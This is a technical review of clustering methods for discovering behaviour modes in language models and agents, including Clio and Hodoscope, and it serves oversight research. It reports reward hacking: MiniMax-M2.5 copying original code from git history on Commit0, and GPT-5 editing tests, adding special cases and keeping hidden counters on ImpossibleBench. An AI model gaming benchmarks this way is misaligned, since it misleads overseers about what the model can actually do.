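*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a clustering of sentences from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The data had no experimental conditions for the clusters to recover. The researchers averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence, which gave 2,880 numbers per sentence. They sampled 25,000 of the 153,622 sentences, kept 100 principal components with 78% of the variance, and rescaled every point to length 1. They then ran mini-batch k-means with k = 12.

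To interpret the clusters, the researchers compared them with separate labels for what each sentence did in the reasoning. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if the two groupings match exactly. Across 20,366 sentences, the score was only 0.131. Some clusters tended loosely towards solving and answering, and others towards reading and reconstructing the environment.

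The clusters may reflect a property the labels don't cover, such as a sentence's subject, length or position in the run. Alternatively, k-means may have divided a continuous cloud into 12 pieces. HDBSCAN classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise, which favours the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions. The researchers chose k-means partly because it assigned every sentence to a cluster, which helped them analyse how reasoning changes over time. That is a reasonable use of k-means, but it doesn't require the 12 clusters to be separate modes.

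### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

A model can give many different answers to the same prompt. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) groups these answers by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. Its main experiments used 500 different continuations per question, each up to 20 tokens long, sampled from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

They represented each continuation with two sets of numbers. One was a text embedding. The other was an attribution vector, which estimates how much each internal feature of the prompt contributed to the continuation. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate the computation in part of a layer. For feature $j$ and output token $t$, the attribution is

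$$A_{j\to t}=h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell_t$ is the token's logit, the score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Cho and colleagues first subtract the average logit over all tokens. If a feature has an activation of 2, and raising it by a small amount raises the logit 0.3 times as much, its attribution is 0.6. The vector for a whole continuation averages these values over its tokens.

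The clustering then minimises

$$\mathcal L=H(C)+\beta\left[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{mechanism}}\right],\qquad H(C)=-\sum_k P_k\ln P_k.$$

This is called a rate-distortion objective, after the theory of data compression. The rate is the amount of information in a compressed description, and the distortion is the error compression introduces. Here the rate $H(C)$ grows when there are more clusters or their sizes are more equal. $P_k$ is cluster $k$'s share of the total weight, and continuations to which the model assigns higher probability get more weight. $D_{\text{meaning}}$ is the average squared distance from an embedding to its cluster's centre. $D_{\text{mechanism}}$ is the average absolute distance from an attribution vector to its cluster's median.

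The algorithm starts with a single cluster and splits clusters when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for adding another. Splitting a cluster with 40% of the weight into equal halves raises the rate by 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28, so the split must reduce the distortion term by more than that. Another step removes a cluster if merging its members into other clusters improves the objective.

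Each continuation goes to the cluster with the lowest sum of distortion and a penalty of $-\ln P_k$, where $P_k$ is the cluster's share of the total weight. The penalty is 0.7 for a cluster with half the weight and 4.6 for one with 1%, so an unusual answer stays in a small cluster only if it fits there much better than in a large one.

The parameter $\beta$ controls the number of clusters, k, which the analyst doesn't set directly, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism. When Cho and colleagues asked a model who sang a certain song, they got three clusters with $\beta=0.5$, five with 0.75 and nine with 1.0. The three clusters at $\beta=0.5$ differed mainly in style. Answers in one named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, those in another named a band and described it, and those in the third named an artist with little formatting. The model made up many artists,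 and the names varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters would not have helped someone separate true answers from invented ones.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with k-means run on either the embeddings or the attribution vectors, choosing k to give about the same rate. Their method had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings. The comparison favours their method because it directly minimises combined distortion, while each k-means run uses only one of the two kinds of vector. K-means also normally minimises squared distances, whereas attributions are scored here by absolute distances. This probably explains why, in some settings, k-means had more than three times the attribution distortion of their method even when run on the attribution vectors. On Gemma3-4B, k-means on attribution vectors was competitive when $\gamma$ was high.

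### Steering towards a cluster of answers

Cho and colleagues used steering to test the clusters without relying on the distortion score. They took the most central continuation in each cluster, selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions, and changed those features' activations. At a strength of −1 they switched off features that supported the continuation, and at +1 they doubled their activations. If the continuations in a cluster shared a mechanism, the logits of the other members should have risen with the strength.

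On a set of ambiguous questions, the correlation between steering strength and the change in logits was between 0.20 and 0.39 when the features came from a cluster's central answer. It was between 0.10 and 0.23 when they came from a random member of the cluster, and close to zero when they came from clusters based on meaning alone. One cluster contained answers about a production company paying for renovations on a television programme. Doubling the central answer's features raised the logits of the other answers in that cluster by 0.598 on average, compared with 0.068 for a random member's features.

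The way Cho and colleagues chose the features made some effect likely. An attribution already estimates how much a feature supports a continuation's logits, so doubling the features with the largest attributions should raise that continuation's logits. The effect on other members of the cluster is more informative, though similar wording could explain part of it, since continuations with many of the same tokens also share logits.

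The advantage of the central continuation also depended on the data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that Cho and colleagues used without the choices, steering clearly worked on Qwen3-4B. But the central continuation did no better than a random member of the cluster, with correlations of 0.524 and 0.525 in one setting. The clusters may have been so uniform that any member represented them well. On Qwen3-8B, the correlations were small for every method.

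These experiments measured logits for previously sampled answers, not how often the model would produce a new answer of the same kind. The method may also be harder to apply to long agent runs, because it traces each answer only to features of the prompt. In a check on Qwen3-4B, text the model had already written accounted for about 55% of the attribution by the 30th token. A test edit near the end of a run may depend much more on the preceding actions than on the original request.

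### Clusters of susceptibilities

Gordon and colleagues study how each part of a language model would respond if its training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. They call this response a susceptibility. The idea is similar to how physicists learn about a molecule's structure by recording which frequencies of light it absorbs.

They estimate it without retraining the model:

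1. Start from the trained weights and sample many nearby settings, favouring those with a low loss.
2. For a token $y$ in context $x$, measure how its loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ differs from the average loss $L(w)$ at each setting $w$.
3. For a component $C$ of the model, such as an attention head, measure how much the average loss changes when only that component's weights move. Call this $\phi_C(w)$.
4. Calculate how the two measurements vary together:

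$$\chi_{xy}^C=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\,\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right].$$

Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 32 components of Pythia-14M, a very small language model with 14 million parameters, so each token in context became a point with 32 coordinates. They did this for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 text collections, which included code, legal documents, scientific articles and emails.

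To find clusters, they linked each point to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points. They then searched for groups with low conductance. For a group $S$, this is

$$\text{Cond}(S)=\frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\{\text{vol}(S),\text{vol}(\bar S)\}},$$

where $\bar S$ is the rest of the graph, $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total strength of the links between the two, and $\text{vol}(S)$ is the sum of each member's total link strength. If the members of a small group have a combined link strength of 100, and links leaving the group account for 10 of it, the conductance is 0.1. A random set of points has a conductance of about 1, because nearly all its links lead elsewhere.

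The search runs a random walk that keeps returning to a randomly chosen starting point, and ranks the other points by how often the walk reaches them. It then goes down the ranking and keeps the group with the lowest conductance. It rejects groups with fewer than 20 points, and groups that contain more than 99% of the points reached, since these are usually part of one large, dense mass. It then removes the points it has dealt with and starts again elsewhere.

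This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, so more than a third of the tokens were in no cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, which the researchers reviewed. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, one theme described more than 90% of the examples.

Some clusters separated identical tokens by use. An asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics went into different clusters, as did opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a noun or pronoun. Several clusters matched consecutive parts of a structure, such as the opening bracket of a web page tag, its name, its attributes and the closing tag.

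### Patterns in the text or structure in the model

Gordon and colleagues also use "mode", but to mean a pattern in the training data rather than a behaviour mode. Suppose three contexts end in a full stop. A capitalised word always comes after the first, a new line always comes after the second, and the two are equally likely after the third. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns, gives two patterns for these probabilities. One averages the two continuations, and the other contrasts capitalised words with new lines. The third context has a weight of zero on the contrast because its two continuations are equally likely.

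They prove that a susceptibility is a combination of responses to such patterns:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi.$$

Here $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly a context pattern $\alpha$ and a continuation pattern $\beta$ explain why $y$ follows $x$. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities and form clusters. Tokens can also cluster together because the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

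The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}$ depend only on the text, so it is unclear how much of the clustering comes from the model and how much from regularities an analyst could find by sorting the text. Many clusters are easy to describe from one or two neighbouring tokens, such as commas in lists of email addresses or exponents after a double asterisk. The final tokens in a typical cluster were about as varied as if they had been drawn from two to four equally common tokens.

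Several checks suggest that the susceptibilities add information. In one, Gordon and colleagues replaced the sampled weights with random Gaussian noise around the trained weights and found 288 clusters instead of 510. These clusters were smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The original result therefore depends on sampling weights that keep the loss low.

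The researchers also looked for the same patterns in sparse autoencoders. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the sampled examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens in other clusters. The autoencoders were for Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. This agreement makes it less likely that the matching clusters are artifacts of one method. They could still reflect patterns in the text, because both methods used models trained on the same kind of text.

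The clusters also held together in larger models, with conductance well below 1 when Gordon and colleagues measured it using susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 groups, although these models have presumably learned more patterns. The researchers suggest this may be because sampling is harder in larger models, distances are noisier with more components, and each token involves more patterns at once. They have not tried the method on models close in size to the most capable current ones.

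### Linking behaviour to training examples

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* builds its clusters from a table. Each row is a prompt from a real user, and each column is an example from preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. The entry is

$$S_{ij}=\cos\left(v_{\text{behaviour}}^{(i)},\,v_{\text{data}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where the first vector represents the change in the model's behaviour on prompt $i$ and the second represents training example $j$. Agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage reorders the table so that similar entries form blocks. A block with high values contains prompts on which the behaviour changed in much the same direction as a group of training examples.

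One of the resulting groups contained training examples in which a refusal was rightly preferred. The analyst can therefore inspect these examples as well as the change in behaviour. A high similarity doesn't prove that they caused the change, because other examples may have had the same effect. Retraining the model without the examples in the group would test whether they did.

### What internal clustering adds and requires

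In Cho and colleagues' data, some answers with similar meanings had different attributions, and some with different meanings had similar ones. Attributions could therefore help an analyst judge whether one fix will work for all versions of a behaviour. Activations can also be available before the model writes anything, as in the sycophancy experiment.

The two oldest studies give the clearest evidence that clustering internal activity has an advantage over clustering outputs. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss the poisoned examples and the source tag, and people could confirm each problem by looking at the data. The 2026 studies found interpretable structure, but most of it consists of known personas, styles of answer or patterns in text. These studies give less reason to think that clustering would expose a dangerous behaviour not visible in transcripts.

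None of these methods removes the analyst's choices, and each leaves an alternative explanation that a further control could test:

| Study | What the analyst supplies | What determines the number of groups | A useful further control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Four personas and matching situations | k = 4, known in advance | Four differently worded versions of one persona |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Sentences, a layer and labels for comparison | k = 12 | The same clustering on simulated data without groups |
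| Cho and colleagues | A prompt, transcoders and an embedding model | $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | Steering with features from another cluster of similar wording |
| Gordon and colleagues | Text samples and settings for sampling weights | Graph and search settings | Clustering the same tokens by nearby text alone |

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Saving an activation takes one pass through the model, while attributions require a further backward pass for each continuation. Susceptibilities require many sampled versions of the weights. Gordon and colleagues used 16 GPUs at once for Pythia-14M and 40 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with each run taking up to five days.

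## Modes found by clustering conversations and agent actions

Conversations are much cheaper to cluster than susceptibilities. Anthropic's Clio groups users' conversations with the company's Claude models, at an estimated cost of $49 per 100,000 conversations at late-2024 prices. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) present Clio as a way to find uses and abuses that nobody at the company had thought to look for. Hodoscope (2026) does something similar for agents' actions, but it looks for differences between groups of runs.

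### From conversations to named clusters

Clio works in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences, such as what the user wanted overall. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups the embeddings.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a name and description that fit the members but not their neighbours.
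5. The larger model sorts the clusters into broader categories, which an analyst can browse as a tree.

The question in the first step determines what the clusters describe. Two requests for tax advice will probably fall into the same cluster if the question is about the topic, but they may fall into different clusters if the question is about the user's style of prompting. This step also accounts for $45 of the $49, because the small model has to process every conversation.

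The names of thousands of clusters may not fit into a single prompt, so Clio builds the hierarchy in parts. It embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each. Claude proposes broader categories for every neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best category and renames the categories to match their contents. If $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$ and there are $L$ levels, the target sizes follow

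$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

A three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top has about 100 categories in the middle, so each level has one-tenth as many as the level below. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering to build the hierarchy but judged the results worse than Claude's.

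### Neighbourhoods in a continuum

Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold" and use k-means to mark out neighbourhoods in it, without claiming that these are separate kinds of conversation. They therefore choose k to give a useful resolution, not to estimate a true number of clusters. They adjust it to the size of the data set, and it can run to many thousands.

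If k grows in proportion to the data, the average cluster stays the same size. At the 100 conversations per cluster assumed in the cost estimate, a sample of 100,000 would give 1,000 clusters and a sample of a million would give 10,000, even if people used Claude in the same ways in both. Several clusters can also describe the same activity, so the size of one cluster may understate how common that activity is.

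Anthropic does not disclose the exact values of k. An abuser who knew them could estimate how many conversations a campaign could include before it was likely to form its own cluster. Keeping them secret is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking how much the published results depend on k.

### What the 94% accuracy measures

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without labels. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to one. It placed 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

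The clusters in this test seldom mixed categories. But the researchers supplied the 20 categories, so the test doesn't show that Clio would have found them on its own. When Clio built the whole hierarchy itself, most of its categories were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under a heading that also covered technology problems. The test was also easier than a search for an unusual mode, because the categories averaged nearly 1,000 chats each.

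On 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, the more relevant test for safety work, accuracy dropped to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlap between categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Staff also reviewed 5,904 assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of those from conversations that safety tools had flagged. The reviewers checked only the members of each cluster, so they couldn't tell how many conversations outside it would fit the name equally well.

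In a separate check of 200 conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests.

### Abuse that shows only across conversations

Clio has been most clearly successful at finding behaviour that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. A third case involved accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

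Several of these campaigns varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped the conversations because it compares meanings. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many campaigns Clio missed or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often it does. Staff investigate a cluster before acting, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on clusters.

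Anthropic also used Clio when it did not know what to expect. After it released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it clustered conversations in which Claude used this ability. Before the US elections that year, it had Claude select conversations related to politics and clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

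For these safety investigations, Anthropic switches off two privacy protections that Clio uses in other analyses. One discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and the other uses a model to remove any cluster whose description contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts and 1.5% of the summaries contained private information, while none of the cluster descriptions did.

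Later research has focused on whether this protection holds. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such insights, and *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests cluster-level summaries for leaks. *CALLIOPE* (2026) proposes a way to study AI use privately without embeddings.

### Modes of use and modes of the model

Like the keyword campaign, most of Clio's published clusters are modes of use rather than modes of Claude's behaviour, because they group conversations by what the user asked for. If 500 users ask Claude to fix a failing test, a summary of the request will be much the same whether Claude repairs the code or deletes the test, so Clio may put all 500 conversations in one cluster.

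To find behaviour modes, an analyst can change the question in the first step, for example to "How did the assistant carry out the task?" K-means might then separate the repairs from the deletions. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the clusters of requests and measure a behaviour within each one. For example, Clio's interface can colour clusters by their share of refusals. This shows which kinds of request the model tends to refuse, but not whether it refuses in different ways.

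Tamkin and colleagues used the second approach to study Anthropic's safety classifiers. For a sample of 500,000 conversations, they compared each cluster's flag rate with the average level of concern Claude assigned it on a five-point scale. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers flagged some clusters far more than the scores seemed to justify, including advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged others too little, most notably translations of sexually explicit text.

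These are behaviour modes of the classifiers, and clustering the requests was enough to find them because the errors depended on the subject. If an agent edited tests on some tasks but not on others, and the requests were nearly identical, clustering requests would be much less likely to reveal the difference. The study also treated Claude's concern scores as the truth, although they correlated imperfectly with human ratings (0.84 in a check of 200 conversations). When Claude and a classifier disagreed, the mistake could therefore be Claude's.

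### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

Hodoscope analyses an agent's actions instead of the requests it received. The analyst supplies at least two groups of runs, such as several models on the same benchmark or one model under two conditions. Zhong and colleagues reasoned that misbehaviour is seldom equally common in every group, so a loophole that only one model exploits should appear as a kind of action that the other models rarely take.

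For each action, a language model reads the tool call and its result, then writes about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in the web framework Django, the model writes that the agent read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. The model is instructed to leave out the names of files and libraries and to state when an action failed. Zhong and colleagues refined these instructions on 19 ordinary actions until similar actions from different codebases had similar embeddings.

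Hodoscope embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to place them on a two-dimensional map. While it makes the map, it duplicates actions from the smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate. It then removes the duplicates and estimates each group's density, $\hat f_g$, by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every action from group $g$ and averaging the bumps. The density difference at a point $p$ is

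$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $K$ is the number of groups of runs, not the number of clusters. The map shows positive values in red and negative values in blue.

Suppose a patch of the map contains 2% of model A's actions, 0.1% of model B's and 0.3% of model C's. The average for B and C is 0.2%, so the difference for A is 1.8 percentage points. Another patch of the same size might contain 20% of A's actions and 15% of each of the others'. Its difference is 5 points, so it would look redder on average, even though the behaviour is much less specific to A. Subtraction favours common behaviours, whereas dividing A's share by the others' average would favour rare ones.

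A reviewer can click on points in the red areas or read the actions in a suggested order. The order starts with the action that has the highest density weight. After that, each next action is the one with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ contains the actions already chosen, and $w$ turns the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 1 from the nearest chosen action scores 0.9. One with a weight of 0.3 at a distance of 4 scores 1.2 and therefore comes first. This stops the reviewer from reading twenty near-copies of the same action.

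Hodoscope never assigns actions to clusters, so there is no number of clusters to choose. Instead, a person picks out clusters by eye on a t-SNE map, which distorts their sizes and the gaps between them. This distortion affects comparisons between groups less than it affects ordinary readings of such a map. All groups share the same map, and t-SNE is good at keeping neighbours together, so a patch with points from only one model probably reflects a real difference in the summaries. The distances in the review score are less trustworthy. Zhong and colleagues treat the colours as a guide for readers, not as a statistical test.

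### The loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found a distinctive group of actions from MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was searching the project's history for the version that still had the original code, then copying it. Nobody had reported this loophole before. The benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again.

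| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost two. A loss of two tasks could be due to chance for any one model. The evidence of copying is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, because the reviewers had read the copying actions and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

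Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two known problems. They compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary coding tasks with its actions on the impossible versions from ImpossibleBench. The map showed separate regions for changing tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden counters, and reviewers needed to read only 12 actions to identify these methods. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models and found a group of `git log` commands that made up 2.0% of iQuest-Coder-V1's actions. The team had designed ImpossibleBench, so its members knew what cheating there looked like, but they describe the SWE-bench search as blind.

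### How soon a reviewer meets the first case

To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of misbehaviour, such as an edit to a test file. They then counted how many actions from the target group a reviewer would read before reaching the first such case. They repeated this ten times for each benchmark, using a random half of the actions and a new map each time. The table gives average ranks, so lower is better.

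| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The ranks for random order are roughly what we would expect from the frequency of misbehaviour. Clear cases made up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench. A random search for a behaviour that makes up a share $p$ of actions takes about $1/p$ actions on average, which gives about 6, 91 and 30 respectively.

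Hodoscope's central idea, comparing groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and even there the figure of 62 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72 over the ten repetitions. Without the comparison, the ranking favoured areas where the target group's own actions were dense, which was enough to find the git commands on the other two benchmarks almost at once. Some form of density weighting helped on all three benchmarks, and spreading the reading over the map without it was worse than reading at random.

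Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where embedding the raw text instead moved the first case from rank 3 to rank 31. Raw actions probably grouped by codebase there, as Hodoscope's designers had feared. The summaries didn't need a strong model, since GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did nearly as well as GPT-5.2 in combination with an older embedding model. Processing 11,855 actions with the default models cost about $35.

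The ranks apply only to a reviewer who already knows which group to examine and recognises misbehaviour on sight. Someone who didn't know the group and read four actions from each of the 15 models on Commit0 would read 60 in total. A reviewer who missed the first clear case would also have few others to notice, because the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order included an average of only 1.2 clear cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. A `git log` command is easy to miss, and Claude Opus 4.6 described one as routine.

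### Why HDBSCAN did worse

For the HDBSCAN comparison, Zhong and colleagues clustered the other groups' actions on the map, then ranked the target group's actions by how strongly each belonged to one of those clusters, weakest first. The top-ranked actions should be the ones least like anything the other models did.

They tried minimum cluster sizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the size with the best average rank for each benchmark, which required knowing the answers. The best sizes were 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench, so an analyst without the answers would have had no single good setting to choose. Even with this help, HDBSCAN reached the first case at ranks 4, 20 and 87, and on SWE-bench it did worse than random order.

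An action may lie outside the other models' clusters because it is a one-off oddity or because it belongs to a habit that only the target model has. Its membership is weak in both cases, so a reviewer who starts with the weakest members may read dozens of unrelated oddities before reaching a git command. Hodoscope's density difference is high only where the target model has many similar actions and the others have few, so it filters out isolated oddities. For the same reason, it can miss a dangerous action that occurs only once. The Hodoscope and Clio papers both acknowledge that their tools are weak on very rare behaviour.

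The comparison barely tests HDBSCAN in its usual role. An analyst could instead cluster the actions of all the models together and look for clusters in which one model is overrepresented. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare languages in a similar way. They divided the share of Japanese conversations in each cluster by the share in the whole sample, and found that elder care was unusually common in Japanese. Ranking clusters this way would take into account how common a behaviour is in the target group as well as its absence elsewhere. Zhong's team also ran HDBSCAN on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, where a clustering algorithm picks up the map's distortions. The same people built both the tool and the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

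### From a patch on the map to a rule for a judge

Once someone has identified a behaviour, they can use a model to search for more cases. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them, with short comments, to the instructions of four model judges. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71, while GPT-5.4-nano's hardly changed.

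GPT-5.4-mini was the best judge without the examples, but it did worse with them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on those particular tricks and rely less on its own broader judgement. An analyst who gives a strong judge examples of a discovered mode should check that the judge still recognises the other modes.

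### Clustering whole sequences

Some modes are sequences of actions, so order matters. One agent might edit the code, see the tests fail and then edit the tests. Another might edit the tests at the user's request, see them fail and then edit the code. Both runs contain the same three kinds of action. Reinforcement learning researchers worked on grouping whole trajectories before language-model agents became common, since they already had records of every movement an agent made.

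In 2022, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Beyond Rewards*, studied teams of agents whose rewards hid differences in behaviour. In one game, three agents each earned rewards by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar total rewards, but the agents had settled on different hills. The researchers trained a neural network to compress each trajectory into one list of numbers for the whole team and one for each agent. Training maximised

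$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z^i)\right]-\beta\,(D_{\text{agents}}+D_{\text{team}}).$$

The first term is high when the network can predict agent $i$'s action $a_t^i$ from the situation $s_t$ and that agent's list $z^i$. The penalty $D_{\text{agents}}$ keeps each agent's list close to the one predicted from its team's list. $D_{\text{team}}$ keeps the teams' lists close to a Gaussian mixture, which encourages them to form groups. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalties.

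Clustering at the two levels can separate what each agent does from what the team does. In another game, two agents earned rewards if both entered region A, or if one entered A and the other B. Each agent had two modes, going to A or going to B, so four combinations were possible. The team-level lists formed only three main clusters, because the trained teams avoided the unrewarded combination in which both agents went to B.

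Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested the method on OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. They mixed 100 trajectories from each of four training stages, which OpenAI had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. The resulting clusters matched these labels well on a plot. This is encouraging, but each stage had a different version of the agents, so the network could have separated the versions by any consistent difference in how they moved, not only by the labelled behaviour.

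### Runs as paths through HDBSCAN states

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) apply a related idea to language-model agents. They embed each step's action and the environment's reply separately, then join the two embeddings. For each task, they cluster the steps from up to 50 runs with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of 5. Each cluster becomes a numbered state. All noise points go into one additional state, so unrelated unusual steps receive the same number.

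Each run then becomes a path through numbered states, such as 4, 4, 7, 2. For one customer-service task, the researchers drew the paths of a larger set of 100 runs and coloured each state by the share of its runs that succeeded. The paths of successful and failed runs gradually separated. An analyst could use such a drawing to find the step where runs begin to diverge and read the transcripts there.

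Gill and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each task to measure how well the paths through the states predict success. They tested three models on three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. One version of the classifier used only which states a run visited and how often. A second also used pairs of consecutive states, and a third used sequences of up to five. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC was 0.85 without information about order, 0.85 with pairs and 0.82 with the longer sequences. Order clearly helped in only one combination, GPT-5-mini on function calling, where pairs raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.95.

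The order of actions may still matter. Each classifier learned from only about 33 labelled runs, which is very few for learning which sequences of five states matter. Some states may also be enough to predict the outcome by themselves, so the steps before them add little.

Clustering steps into states loses some information. A classifier that used the average embedding of a run, without clustering, reached an average AUROC of 0.87. On the customer-service tasks, the best AUROC from states fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the clustering included one model's written reasoning along with its actions and the replies. The advantage of states is that a person can read the steps in each one and follow a run from state to state.

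Two features of the method limit its use for finding unknown behaviour modes. The method clusters each task separately, so state 7 in one task is unrelated to state 7 in another, and an analyst can't directly count a habit that spans many tasks. The classifier and the colours also depend on success labels. If an agent passed a coding task by editing the tests, the drawing would colour its path as a success. The HDBSCAN states don't depend on these labels, so an analyst could still look for successful runs that take an unusual path.

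## How rare modes are lost

An analyst can lose a rare mode in four ways. The sample may contain no examples of it. The algorithm may absorb the examples into a larger cluster. A rule may discard them as noise or as too few to count. Or they may form a cluster that nobody reads or that is given a harmless-sounding name. A mode with an 80% chance of surviving each of these has only a 41% chance of surviving all four. Extra effort at one stage doesn't repair a loss at another. For example, restarting the clustering algorithm won't find a mode that is missing from the sample.

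### Modes that never enter the sample

Suppose a mode occurs in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If a mode occurs in 1 run out of 10,000 on average, a sample of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Even one example is seldom enough for clustering, since a single point can't show that a behaviour recurs. The table shows roughly how many runs an analyst needs for a 95% chance of at least one example, and of at least ten.

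| Share of runs with the mode | Runs for one example | Runs for ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,700 |
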